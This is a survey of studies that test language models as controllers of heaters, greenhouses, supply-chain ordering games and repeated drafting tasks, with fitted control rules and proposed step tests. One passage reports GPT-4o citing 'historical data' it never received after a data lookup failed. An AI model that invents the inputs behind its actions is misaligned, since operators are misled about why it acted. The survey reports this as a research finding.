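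A controller that adjusts its previous setting in proportion to the error is using integral action. On its own, this would not settle in a box that loses no heat. Let e be the number of degrees by which the box is too cold and u the heater level. If

u(t) = u(t−1) + K e(t) and e(t+1) = e(t) − 0.255 u(t),

then

e(t+1) = (2 − 0.255K) e(t) − e(t−1).

For any K small enough to be realistic here, the solution oscillates with constant amplitude. Qwen-3's adjustment of 0.1 for 0.17 °C gives a K of about 0.6 and one full oscillation every 16 minutes. A mixture of proportional and integral action could follow a steadily rising setpoint without lasting error or oscillation, which would fit Qwen-3's result. But a few single replies can't establish that Qwen-3 used such a mixture, and a model's explanation may not describe how it arrived at its answer.

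By the same arithmetic, low gain is a plausible cause of Mistral's lag. A proportional controller that removes a fraction k of the error each minute follows a steadily moving setpoint 1/k minutes late, even without any delay. A lag of 15 to 20 minutes corresponds to a k of 0.05 to 0.07. At minute 30, Mistral set the heater to 0.30 when the box was 1.97 °C too cold, which gives a k of about 0.04. However, Mistral's heater also had short, high peaks that a constant gain would not produce.

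### Why the same model tracked smoothly and overshot

Østensen and colleagues describe Qwen-3's tracking in the main test as accurate and its heater use as fairly smooth. They later report that the same model frequently overshot and undershot the setpoint in a test without a forecasting tool. The model planned one minute ahead in the main test and ten minutes ahead in the second test. If the harness carried out each ten-minute plan in full, the last action relied on a measurement nine minutes old.

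One of the published plans would have ended about 1.5 °C above the setpoint, according to the forecasting model's figures. The box was at 25.93 °C, and the setpoint was due to reach 26.74 °C by the end of the plan. Without the tool, Qwen-3 planned heater levels that rose from 0.82 to 1.00 and said this would avoid overshooting. By the model's figures, the full plan would have warmed the box by 2.3 °C. With the tool, Qwen-3 tested two plans from a similar starting point and chose one with a predicted final error of 0.41 °C.

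The tool seems to have helped by correcting a poor estimate of the heater's strength. If the forecasts came from the same simulation that served as the test box, they were almost perfect, and the benefit would be smaller on real hardware. The study describes the overshoot in words and curves but doesn't report how often it occurred or how large it was.

### Language model, predictive and learned control on real hardware

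*Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025) had already compared three kinds of controller in a physical box of the same dimensions, a miniature greenhouse with a live plant inside. The controllers were GPT-4o, a predictive controller that uses a fitted model of the greenhouse to choose its actions, and a controller that learned by trial and error over 100,000 simulated steps.

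The predictive controller had the lowest tracking error, but the temperature sensor was accurate only to ±0.5 °C, so the researchers do not claim that any of the three was superior. GPT-4o and the predictive controller both oscillated somewhat around the setpoint. The learned controller kept the temperature smoother by running the fan throughout, which wasted heat. A conventional controller also oscillated in this greenhouse, so equipment such as a fan that can only be on or off may be part of the cause. The comparison also slightly favours GPT-4o, because the curves show the best of several versions.

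Rasheed and colleagues fitted dynamic models, including an ARX model, to the greenhouse but not to GPT-4o's actions. Their prompt contained only the current temperatures and the target, with no advice to act gently near the setpoint, so fitting an ARX model to GPT-4o's actions would be more informative in these runs than in the later NTNU runs.

In a companion study, *Large Language Models for Control* (2025), the same three researchers gave GPT-4o either a forecasting model or a database of past runs. The forecasting versions tried more heater levels but did not reliably reduce the error, and some still oscillated near the target. These results support forecasting less strongly than the NTNU simulation does.

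The database held records of the predictive controller, which the prompt recommended as a guide, so a gain measured from that version could partly reflect the predictive controller's behaviour. In one case the data lookup failed, and GPT-4o set the heater to 0.75, turned on the fan and cited "historical data" it had never received. A log of only temperatures and actions would not show that an input was missing.

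### Two heaters and a slow reply

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) compared language models with a PID controller on two small laboratory heaters. A fan cooled one heater throughout, and the controller had to keep the average temperature of the two at a setpoint. The table gives the time-weighted mean absolute error in degrees.

| Controller | Hardware | Simulation |
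|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.2 | not tested | 1.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | not tested | 2.12 |

The researchers call the performance similar to PID control. GPT-3.5's error was 35% larger than the PID controller's on the hardware, but three times as large in the simulation.

These scores reflect both the language model and the software agents that checked its actions. One agent checked whether each proposed action would bring the average temperature closer to the setpoint, and another checked the power limits. If either rejected an action, the model tried again. On the hardware, GPT-3.5 needed 39 new attempts because of temperature and 20 because of power. The checks therefore filtered out some actions in the wrong direction, so a gain estimated from the applied actions would describe the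 model and its checkers together.

On the hardware, the model took an average of 34 seconds to make a decision, with a range of 11 to 73 seconds. Meanwhile, the heaters kept running at their old power, so the temperatures the model had read were out of date when its action arrived. In the simulation, the researchers paused the heaters for a fixed planning interval, which removed this variation. The study did not separate the effect of delay from that of the model's choices.

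The models also made poor forecasts. In one 30-second example, the predicted temperature rose about seven times as fast as the actual temperature, partly because the calculation ignored heat losses. A controller that overestimates its heater's effect this much would tend to heat too little. Qwen-3's ten-minute plan, by contrast, provided too much heat.

### Networks, crops and robots

In *Large Language Models for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Kara, Mate and colleagues used models with 8 to 12 billion parameters to manage software that adjusts itself while running. In one task, the model set the transmission power and routes of a wireless sensor network. In the other, it cut and restored connections to contain malware. They repeated each configuration ten times with different random seeds. The heating studies did not report doing this.

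On the sensor network, a Qwen3.5-9B agent with tools lost 6.5% of data packets, compared with 11.4% for rules written by experts, but used 12% more energy. Neither packet loss nor energy use had a setpoint, so there is no error from which to calculate a gain. Kara and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may not reflect stability and smoothness.

Software limits blocked 60% of the changes that Gemma 3 12B proposed for the sensor network, and every blocked change was an attempt to raise power beyond its maximum. Repeated requests to exceed a limit could accompany integrator windup, but the study contains no evidence that error accumulated.

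*Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna agents to water and fertilise a simulated wheat crop for 241 days. The agents reached 69% of the yield of a controller trained by reinforcement learning in the same conditions. With a different climate and soil, they harvested 6,519 kg per hectare and the trained controller only 110 kg, mostly because the trained controller failed outside its training conditions. Yield depends on the whole season, so it does not show how strongly or quickly the agents responded to a dry week.

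In the Anthropic study *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested models up to Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 on simulated and real robots. In one task, a model steered a four-legged robot around four points while a hidden, growing drift corrupted its commands. This is close to an identification experiment, because the experimenters know the disturbance and can log the model's correction, but they scored only task performance. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a test in which leading language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks.

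### Controlling a system and designing its controller

A model can also write or tune a controller that then runs without it. Berman and colleagues compared this approach with direct control on the same four-legged robot. Several models wrote programs that balanced the robot for nearly two seconds, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 did far worse when they drove the motors directly. The researchers paused the simulator between decisions, so slow replies do not explain the difference. In real time, direct control would need about 83 decisions per second, and the models managed fewer than one.

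Nosrati and colleagues describe a similar use in which the model proposes PID gains and a person or a simulation evaluates them. The review *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) finds this kind of limited support more credible for buildings than unconstrained autonomous control.

Research on controller design also uses the measurements that direct-control studies lack. *Benchmarking and Reasoning Distillation of Large Language Models for Feedback Controller Design* (2026) scores each design on overshoot, steady-state error and the time to reach half the target. These scores describe the controller that the model designed and don't measure how the same model would behave if it chose each action itself.

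### A step test for each system

Most of these experiments already record nearly all the data needed to identify the system's dynamics, but they don't include a sudden, known change from a steady state. The table lists one such change for each system.

| Study | Main scores | Model fitted to the plant | Change to introduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Østensen and colleagues | tracking error, heater and fan use | heater and fan strength | a small jump in the setpoint |
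| Rasheed and colleagues | tracking error, heater and fan use | several, including ARX | a jump well above the sensor's uncertainty |
| Vyas and Mercangöz | tracking error, reply time | heat equations, used as a simulation | switching on the cooling fan partway through |
| Kara and colleagues | energy, packet loss, infection, connectivity | none | sudden interference on one radio link |
| Kaushik and colleagues | yield, reward, resources | none | a soil-moisture target and an abrupt dry spell |
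| Berman and colleagues | task success or progress | none | one fixed jump in the command drift |

For the simulated NTNU box, the experimenter could keep the fan off and raise the setpoint by 0.1 °C per minute. The heater would work at about 0.4, away from both limits. After 20 minutes, the setpoint would jump by 0.2 °C, then continue to rise at the same rate for another 40 minutes. Comparing twenty runs with a jump up, twenty with a jump down and twenty with no jump would separate the response to the jump from random variation.

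The candidate rules would produce different results. A proportional controller with a gain of 0.16 would trail the rising setpoint by about 2.5 °C and take 17 minutes to correct half of the jump, without overshoot. A controller that only adjusts its previous setting, with K = 0.6, would overshoot by nearly the whole 0.2 °C and keep oscillating with a 16-minute period. A mixture of the two would overshoot and then settle.

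To estimate the rule itself, the harness could add a small, recorded random amount to each heater command in further runs. The experimenter would then fit

u(t) = a u(t−1) + b_0 e(t) + b_1 e(t−1) + c + ε(t),

where u is the level the model requested, c is a constant and ε is the unexplained remainder. An a near 1 would point to integral action. Half of the runs should be without the prompt's advice about small errors, and each version needs some runs in which the harness deletes all earlier messages. If a is near 1 with the messages and near 0 without them, the model was relying on its transcript to carry the correction from one minute to the next.

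## Experiments in which models order stock through delays

Supply chains have long, known delays, which most of the heating experiments lacked. A shop that orders more beer today may wait weeks before its stock rises. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 let language models place the orders in such a chain. Two fitted an ordering rule to the models' decisions, and the other four measured only costs or the variability of orders.

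### The beer game

The beer game is a decades-old classroom simulation of four firms in a chain: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every firm receives a delivery, ships what it can to its customer and decides how much to order from the next firm up or, in the factory's case, how much to brew. Only the retailer sees what consumers buy. In a common version, an order takes two weeks to reach the supplier and the goods take two more weeks to arrive. Each week, a firm pays 0.50 for each case in stock and 1.00 for each case it owes a customer.

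Small changes in consumer demand usually cause larger swings in orders, and the swings grow from the retailer to the factory. This is the bullwhip effect. A common measure is the variance of a firm's orders divided by the variance of consumer demand, so a ratio above 1 means amplification. Firms can have business reasons for amplifying demand, such as ordering in batches or stocking up while prices are low. In a 2006 experiment, Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue removed those reasons and told participants how demand was distributed, but the bullwhip effect remained.

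The game has the parts of a feedback loop, and its rules specify most of them. The firm's stock is the plant, the order is the action, and the delay is four weeks. Orders can't be negative, and no supplier can ship goods it doesn't have. The costs imply a setpoint, which is the stock level that minimises them. Decades of human play provide a baseline. A backlog that grows while the supplier has no stock resembles integrator windup, but it consists of goods owed in the plant rather than a sum stored in the controller.

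### Sterman's ordering rule

In 1989, John Sterman ran the game with human players and described their orders with one rule. A player starts from the demand they expect and adds a correction for stock:

order(t) = max(0, D(t) + α [S′ − S(t) − β L(t)]).

D(t) is the expected demand, S(t) is the stock on hand minus the backlog, and L(t) is the supply line, the goods ordered but not yet received. S′ is the target. The gain α is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week, and β is the share of the supply line that the player counts. Expected demand follows the incoming orders:

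D(t) = θ × latest incoming order + (1 − θ) × D(t−1).

Sterman in effect applied system identification to the players, and *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) gives his average estimates as θ = 0.36, α = 0.26, β = 0.34 and S′ = 17. The average player tried to close about a quarter of the gap each week but counted only about a third of the goods already on the way.

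An example with a single firm shows why β matters. Suppose customers take 4 cases a week and the firm orders 4 to replace them. Its stock starts 20 cases below normal, and deliveries arrive four weeks after the order. Each week, the firm also subtracts the counted share of the extra cases on order from the shortfall, and orders 0.26 times the result. The table gives the shortfall, with a minus sign for a surplus.

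| Share of supply line counted | Week 0 | Week 4 | Week 6 | Week 8 | Week 10 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (β = 0) | 20 | 14.8 | 4.4 | −4.6 | −8.3 | −6.9 |
| About a third (β = 0.34) | 20 | 14.8 | 5.7 | −0.9 | −3.3 | −2.9 |
| All (β = 1) | 20 | 14.8 | 8.1 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

The firm that ignores its supply line orders 5.2 extra cases in each of the first four weeks, so it has ordered 20.8, more than the shortfall, before the first one arrives. It keeps ordering extra because its stock is still low, and it ends up with a surplus of 41% of the original shortfall. Sterman's average player would overshoot by 17%. The firm that counts its whole supply line does not overshoot, because each order immediately raises the total of stock and supply line, whatever the delivery delay.

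With β = 0, this is the delayed loop analysed earlier, in which the swings grow only if α exceeds 0.445. At Sterman's estimates, counting too little of the supply line therefore causes overshoot but not instability within a single firm. In a chain, each firm with surplus stock orders less from its supplier, which then has to correct its own stock.

### Separating the chain, the rule and chance

Scripted policies show how much of the bullwhip effect comes from the chain itself. In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), a policy that orders exactly what its customer ordered produced variance ratios of 1.0 at the retailer and 0.7 at the top of the chain. Delay alone therefore does not amplify order variance, but it determines how strongly a given ordering rule does.

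The ordering rule can greatly change the variance ratio in the same supply chain. Joo and colleagues simulated 1,000 sequences of consumer demand, with each value drawn uniformly from the whole numbers 0 to 8. With Sterman's rule and his average parameter estimates, the variance ratio rose from 0.75 at the retailer to 3.76 at the factory. With an order-up-to policy, which always restores stock plus supply line to a fixed target, the ratio stayed between 1.06 and 1.19.

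An order-up-to policy amplifies much more if its target depends on a forecast. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, analyse a firm that moves its forecast a fraction λ of the way to the latest order and holds enough stock for m periods. If demand varies independently from period to period, the first firm multiplies its variance by

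Γ = 1 + 2mλ + 2m²λ² / (2 − λ),

and k firms in a row multiply it by at least Γ^k. With λ = 0.2 and m = 4, Γ is 3.3. In Amar's chain, a policy with the same λ produced ratios of 5.8 at the retailer and 41 at the top, so a standard textbook rule can cause a large bullwhip effect without any human or language model.

Chance adds a third source, because a language model can place different orders in identical situations. Long and colleagues split the variance of a firm's orders into two parts:

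total variance = variance of the average response to demand + average variance between runs with the same demand.

The chain amplifies the second part too. Suppose every firm's stock target varies randomly from period to period with a variance of 1. In Long and colleagues' linear model, with the same Γ of 3.3, the variance of orders between identical runs is 2 at the first firm and at least 8.6, 31 and 103 at the next three. A small random difference at the retailer can therefore become a large one at the factory in this model, though they do not claim that language models follow it.

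One experiment used a supply chain run by Qwen-3 4B, a small open-weight model. (One of the paper's tables lists it as Qwen2.5 3B.) Across 30 runs with identical demand, the spread in orders was slight at the retailer and much larger further up the chain, and it grew over the weeks. A similar pattern appeared when demand stayed at 4 cases every week, so changes in demand could not have caused it.

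### What the fitted rules show

Joo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol each run a whole chain for 40 days, with a separate agent at each firm. The agents knew the distribution of demand and saw their own supply line. The researchers regressed each day's order on stock, supply line, incoming order and several other quantities, including the agent's previous order. The table compares the estimates across the four firms with Sterman's averages for people.

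| Decision-maker | Share of the stock gap corrected per period | Share of the supply line counted |
|---|---|---|
| Sterman's average player | 0.26 | 34% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.13 to 0.28 | 69% to 90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.14 to 0.25 | 47% to 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.18 to 0.25 | 52% to 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.06 to 0.08 | 27% or less |

Three of the models correct their stock about as strongly as people do but take much more account of goods already on order. Sonnet takes less account of them than people do, and at two firms it orders slightly more when more goods are coming. This does little harm in ordinary conditions because Sonnet also corrects its stock very weakly. With these coefficients, overshoot in the one-firm example is at most about 5% for any retailer, wholesaler or importer (the importer takes the distributor's place in this chain). The calculation includes the effect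 of the previous order but not of new deliveries, for which the paper's table gives no coefficients.

The agents' orders are consistent with the small predicted overshoot. In normal conditions, the average variance ratio was below 1 at every firm in all four chains, so these models smoothed demand. The four chains still cost between 4% (Terra) and 77% (Sonnet) more than the order-up-to policy, mainly because Opus and Sonnet held more stock.

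These coefficients come from logs of a running loop, so feedback may bias them, but random consumer demand and the term for the previous order reduce that risk. Joo and colleagues do not report how well the fitted rule predicts orders in new runs.

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) also fitted a rule of Sterman's type. They compared two models without built-in reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, with two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. Each set-up had 32 runs of 20 periods, with demand again drawn evenly from 0 to 8. In every set-up, the agents gave the supply line less weight than stock (p < 0.001). But the paper reports only the p-values, so a reader cannot calculate a gain or tell whether the models counted 30% or 90% of the supply line.

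Order variance rose by between 74% and 82% along the chain for all four models. Reasoning had little effect on that growth but reduced the variance. The median variance fell from 18.7 with DeepSeek-V3 to 12.3 with DeepSeek-R1, and from 23.1 with GPT-4.1 to 13.9 with GPT-5. The variance of this kind of demand is 6.7, so the two reasoning models' orders typically had about twice the variance of demand. In two experiments where people played the same game, the median variances were 20.5 and 30.9.

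### Studies without a fitted rule

*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found a bullwhip effect in all five models it tested, with ratios of up to 28.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These ratios compare the standard deviations of each firm and its immediate customer, so 28.6 corresponds to a variance ratio of about 819. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) repeated Croson and Donohue's experiment with 11 older models, but tested only whether sharing information reduced the variance of orders.

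| Study | Models | Runs per set-up | Consumer demand | Amplification | Rule fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joo and colleagues | 4 | 10 demand sequences, 40 days | random, 0 to 8 | variance ratio below 1 in normal conditions | yes |
| Jiang, Hong and colleagues | 4 | 32 runs, 20 periods | random, 0 to 8 | variance up 74% to 82% along the chain | yes, p-values only |
| Long and colleagues | 3 in the main test | 30 runs, 25 weeks | 4, then 8 from week 5 | growing spread, shown in plots | no |
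| Zhang and colleagues | 11 | 11 teams, 48 weeks | random, 0 to 8 | effect of sharing on variance only | no |
| Zhao and colleagues | 5 | not given in the main text | not given in the main text | standard deviation ratio up to 28.6 | no |
| Amar | 3 | 3 demand sequences, 12 periods | 12 ± 3 | average variance ratio 7 to 179 | no |

The ratios in this table cannot be used to rank the models, because they are calculated with different formulas and depend on how much demand varies. Amar's consumers always bought about 12 units, so an agent that alternated between ordering nothing and ordering 24 would have a very high ratio even if it never ran out of stock. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna similarly ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions and then bought in large lots, although the game had no fixed cost per order. One retailer run by Luna ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24,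 0, 12 and 0 units. Sterman's rule would describe this behaviour poorly because it responds to every gap in proportion.

In Amar's first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls failed, and the harness recorded each failure as a decision to order zero. This inflated both the variance ratio and the count of rule violations until Amar logged the failures separately.

### How much identical runs differ

Amar also ran the same games twice with GPT-6 Luna. Demand was the same both times, and no calls failed in the games where a fire stopped the supplier's production. In one pair of runs, the variance ratio at the top of the chain was 8.0 the first time and 134.2 the second. The fire had almost no effect on the variance of the factory's orders in the first set of games, but seemed to multiply it by about six in the second. Three runs per condition are far too few to measure how a model responds to a disruption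 in this chain.

Long and colleagues used 30 runs, which makes average costs more reliable, but single runs still differed greatly.

| Model | Average cost | Standard deviation, as a share of the average | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |

Human teams vary even more, which affects the paper's main claim that language models cut costs by up to 80%. The baseline for that claim is the average cost of 11 student teams over 20 weeks, which was 3,207. Four teams with very high costs raised this average, and the median team spent 1,735. GPT-5 mini, without any help, spent 2,142, which is 33% below the average but above the median. Qwen-3 4B spent 728, which is below both.

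### A typhoon warning as a test signal

Joo and colleagues designed their experiment to measure how agents respond to a warning, which also makes it close to a step test. On day 11, all four firms learn that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the import port from day 17. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. The port then either closes for three days or stays open. The runs with and without a warning share the same recorded decisions up to day 11, so on that day the agents' inputs differ only in the warning.

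A warning lets a firm act before any error appears, which engineers call feedforward. The benchmark policy responds proportionately by raising the importer's target by the expected loss, which is 6 units at a 50% chance. When the update pointed towards the port, the benchmark policy ordered 14.0 extra units across the chain by day 15. The Terra chain ordered 12.5 extra units, Sol 25.7, Sonnet 33.1 and Opus 46.8. In the Sol, Sonnet and Opus chains, even the retailers and wholesalers stocked up noticeably, although the port does not supply them directly.

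The warning raised the average cost of all four chains. The increases were clear for Opus (61.9) and Sonnet (169.4), but those for Terra (17.0) and Sol (26.3) could be due to chance. Under the best simple policy, only the importer stocked up, by half the expected loss. This saved an average of 6.3 over 1,000 demand sequences, so even a perfectly sized response could have saved little.

The timing of Sonnet's extra orders is a better explanation than their size for why it lost the most. Scripted policies that ordered the same amount of extra stock during the warning lost 23 to 37, and Opus ordered more than Sonnet but lost less. Only orders from the first two days of the warning could reach the importer before the closure, and Sonnet placed 27% of its extra orders then, compared with 51% for Terra. While the port was closing and closed, the Sonnet chain ordered 30.8 units more than it did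 without a warning, whereas the other three ordered less. Sonnet's wholesaler drained the importer's stock, and the importer's backlog tripled.

Agents that barely count goods on order would be expected to do this, since they have no other sign that they have already bought enough. But the evidence for this link is a comparison of four models that also differ in other ways. Joo and colleagues suggest a direct test, in which the prompt shows each agent the sum of its stock and its goods on order. If the explanation is right, Sonnet's late orders should shrink.

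### Information sharing

Sharing information reduced order swings in some studies but not in others. When Jiang, Hong and colleagues showed every agent the stock and backlog of all four firms, the median variance of orders fell by 10% to 41%, depending on the model. Only the prompt with shared information included an instruction to make "globally optimal decisions", so it may account for part of the improvement.

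In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, sharing clearly reduced variance for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. The paper's main table lists only these two of the 11 models as successes, but its appendix reports a p-value of 0.0042 for Llama 70B, which meets the researchers' threshold. For Qwen-32B, the one-sided test gave p = 0.99, which suggests that sharing made the swings larger. Zhao and colleagues report that one of Qwen-2.5-72B's ratios fell from 13.8 to 4.5. GPT-4o's fell almost to zero, apparently because the agents copied their partners. Its orders therefore hardly varied, but they did not necessarily meet demand.

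The kind of information also matters. Long and colleagues found that telling every firm the current consumer demand reduced average costs for all the models they tested, by 7% for Qwen-3 4B and 18% for GPT-5 mini. With 30 runs and a spread like GPT-5 mini's, an 18% difference is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility helped GPT-4o mini, but the more advanced models did worse with these additions than with current demand alone. Information on stock and supply lines helped little and often worsened the bullwhip effect. This is a reason for caution about the remedy Joo and colleagues propose, although their agents already see their own supply line and would only need to add it to their stock.

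### Order caps, voting and training

A spending limit prevents the largest orders without changing how the model decides. In the 20-week games, it reduced Llama 4 Maverick's average cost by 41%, GPT-5 mini's by 25% and Qwen-3 4B's by 3%. Over 25 weeks, a limit of twice total consumer demand reduced Qwen-3 4B's cost by 22% and the spread between runs from 26% to 12% of the average. A real firm would have to guess such a limit, because it doesn't know total demand in advance. A limit that is too low also blocks the orders needed to meet a lasting rise in demand.

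Majority voting did not help. Long and colleagues sampled each order 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer, but the orders still varied widely between runs. They conclude that the problem comes from the models' ordering policy and not from random sampling alone. In their linear model, voting would have to remove nearly all the randomness to work, because the chain amplifies whatever is left.

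The researchers changed the policy itself by training Qwen-3 4B on simulated games with random demand. They used the costs of all four firms to update one shared model. Its average cost in the standard game fell from 1,585 to 952, the spread between runs halved to 13%, and the highest cost fell from 2,847 to 1,353. When they trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no training.

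Jiang, Hong and colleagues found a similar conflict between one firm's cost and the chain's. When agents shared no information, replacing a single agent upstream of the retailer with a reasoning model lowered that firm's cost but raised the total. One firm's cost therefore does not predict how the whole chain will behave.

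## Experiments that edit an agent's memory, and the search for windup

A firm that ignores its goods on order overshoots because its past orders keep arriving. A language model agent's past also stays with it, in the transcript that the harness adds to each new input. If that transcript worked like the running sum in an integral controller, an agent that had been blocked for a long time would overcorrect once the block ended. Several groups have deleted, shortened or replaced an agent's history and measured the effect. History clearly affects the next action, but no published experiment appears to have tested a language model agent directly for this windup.

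### What windup would require

As in ordinary controllers, windup in an agent would require an error that persists while the agent's action is at its limit, such as a cap on the number of words per edit. Something in the loop would have to accumulate because of that error, and recovery would have to get worse the longer the action stayed at its limit.

Windup makes a controller act too strongly or for too long, so an agent that stops trying after many failures has a different problem, even if its history caused it to stop.

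### Does a transcript add up?

A transcript might plausibly behave like a sum. Under Bayes' rule, each independent observation adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a belief (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the alternative's), so twenty equally informative reports count twenty times as much as one. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that models' predictions about a biased coin changed with the examples in the prompt roughly as Bayes' rule requires, although they started from poor assumptions.

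Older evidence may lose weight, however. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, tested three small models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The models saw 100 random observations from a source that changed abruptly after the fiftieth. The researchers compared the models' predictions with a filter that discounts its previous belief before adding new evidence. For two competing hypotheses, the log-odds follow

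belief(t) = γ × belief(t−1) + evidence(t).

The best-fitting γ was below 1 for every model, and lower after instruction tuning. Engineers call a sum with γ below 1 a leaky integrator. The evidence is indirect, because the models were predicting dice rolls and random numbers rather than reacting to their own failed actions.

A leak would limit windup, so recovery time would increase over the first few blocked steps and then level off. If each blocked step adds 1 to the sum and each step after the release subtracts 1, a pure sum takes as long to return to zero as the block lasted. A leaky sum with γ = 0.9 takes 3.3 steps after a block of 5, 4.8 after 10 and 6.0 after 20, and never more than 6.6.

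The effects of repeated text may also not accumulate at all. A model could treat twenty identical reports as one, or conclude from them that the heater is broken and stop asking for heat. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), models sorted cards by a hidden rule that changed every 10 to 15 rounds. They kept applying the old rule, and these errors did not become rarer as evidence for the new rule built up, although a leaky sum would predict a decline.

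### Removing the history of a stuck draft

Jiang and colleagues, who built the draft-length loop, tested the effect of dialogue history by continuing the same run in two ways after a model had just repeated an earlier failed draft. One continuation kept the whole dialogue, and the other kept only the task, the current draft and the checker's current report. Both continuations had the same number of revisions left.

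The main comparison used 83 overlong drafts by Llama 3.1 8B and 120 short ones by GLM-4 9B, all from the third revision or later. An escape is a next draft that differs from every earlier one. The table shows the percentage-point change when the researchers removed the earlier dialogue.

| Outcome | Llama 3.1 8B | GLM-4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Escape at the next revision | +42.2 | +49.2 |
| Next edit in the right direction | +32.5 | +25.0 |
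| Next edit reduces the error | +18.1 | +24.2 |
| Later return to an old draft | −33.7 | −27.5 |
| Final success | +10.8 | +5.0 |

Without the history, final success rose from 9 to 18 of the 83 Llama runs and from 4 to 10 of the 120 GLM runs, but most runs still failed. Even the doubling for Llama could be due to chance, since an exact paired test gives p = 0.064.

The effect on escape was much less consistent in a second experiment, which used 868 repeated drafts from three other models on three lexical and compositional tasks. Across the nine combinations of model and task, removing the history changed the escape rate by between −61 and +36 points. Final success changed by between −1 and +6 points in eight of the combinations. It rose by 27 points in the ninth, which had only 11 drafts.

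Part of that spread has a mechanical cause. If a model repeats its first draft at the first revision, deleting the history recreates the input that just produced the repeat. With random sampling off, the model usually repeats itself again, as it did in 199 of 209 such cases. Excluding these cases, the range was −17 to +38 points, and removing the history increased escape in seven of the nine combinations. For Qwen3 14B on sentence length, the effect changed from −32 to +13 points.

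A smaller experiment varied how much history remained, using 60 drafts from GLM-4 9B runs that were already repeating themselves at the fourth revision or later. The figures are percentages.

| History kept | Escape | Next edit reduces the error | Later return to an old draft | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.0 | 8.3 | 86.7 | 0.0 |
| Last two drafts and reports | 25.0 | 16.7 | 88.3 | 0.0 |
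| Last draft and report | 51.7 | 25.0 | 76.7 | 3.3 |
| None | 66.7 | 25.0 | 60.0 | 5.0 |

Escape falls steadily as the history gets longer. Longer histories probably contained more copies of the same draft, so copying is a simpler explanation than windup. Some kind of accumulation might also produce this decline, but windup requires a limit on the size of the edits, and the model could add or delete any number of words. The history also made the model repeat itself instead of overcorrecting, which is close to the opposite of windup.

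### Copying, past errors and length

Other experiments support the copying explanation. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured attention, the weights that determine how strongly each earlier word influences the next one. As the history grew, attention to the model's own past responses increased, while attention to the user's messages stayed about the same.

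Another harness in the same study let the history grow to 12 rounds and then cut it back to the latest one. Across eight tasks, Qwen3-8B averaged 68.9 with this method, 64.9 when the harness kept the last six rounds, and 54.4 when it kept everything. GPT-4o-mini's scores, in the same order, were 71.1, 66.0 and 64.6. Periodic clearing resembles resetting an integrator, but the benefit is not evidence of windup because the experiment did not vary how long an action stayed at a limit.

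An integrator stores error, so a history without errors should have no lasting effect on it, whereas copying can happen with or without errors. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) compared models' final answers with their preceding responses and found them equally similar whether the conversation up to that point was good or bad. This favours copying over a sum of past errors as the explanation.

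The length of a transcript can also reduce accuracy. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated this effect from that of past mistakes. The models they tested looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total, and the researchers rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. When every earlier answer was correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, so for these models past mistakes reduced accuracy more than length did.

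Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Jiang and colleagues tested history resets only on models that did not reason in this way, so their results may not carry over to agents that do.

A related experiment, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), had a model update a written counter at every step. Blocks of extra text in the context damaged the counter far more than they damaged the processing of each item. A test for windup should therefore give the agent the current value at every step, so that a lost count is not mistaken for a control fault.

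A model can even pick up habits from a transcript that another model wrote. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, changed the model partway through a series of linked tasks, such as buying several compatible products. On the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. After inheriting the smaller model's transcript, it did both almost as rarely as that model. Habits also passed from the larger model to the smaller one. Deleting the written reasoning weakened the transfer, and summarising the transcript usually weakened it further.

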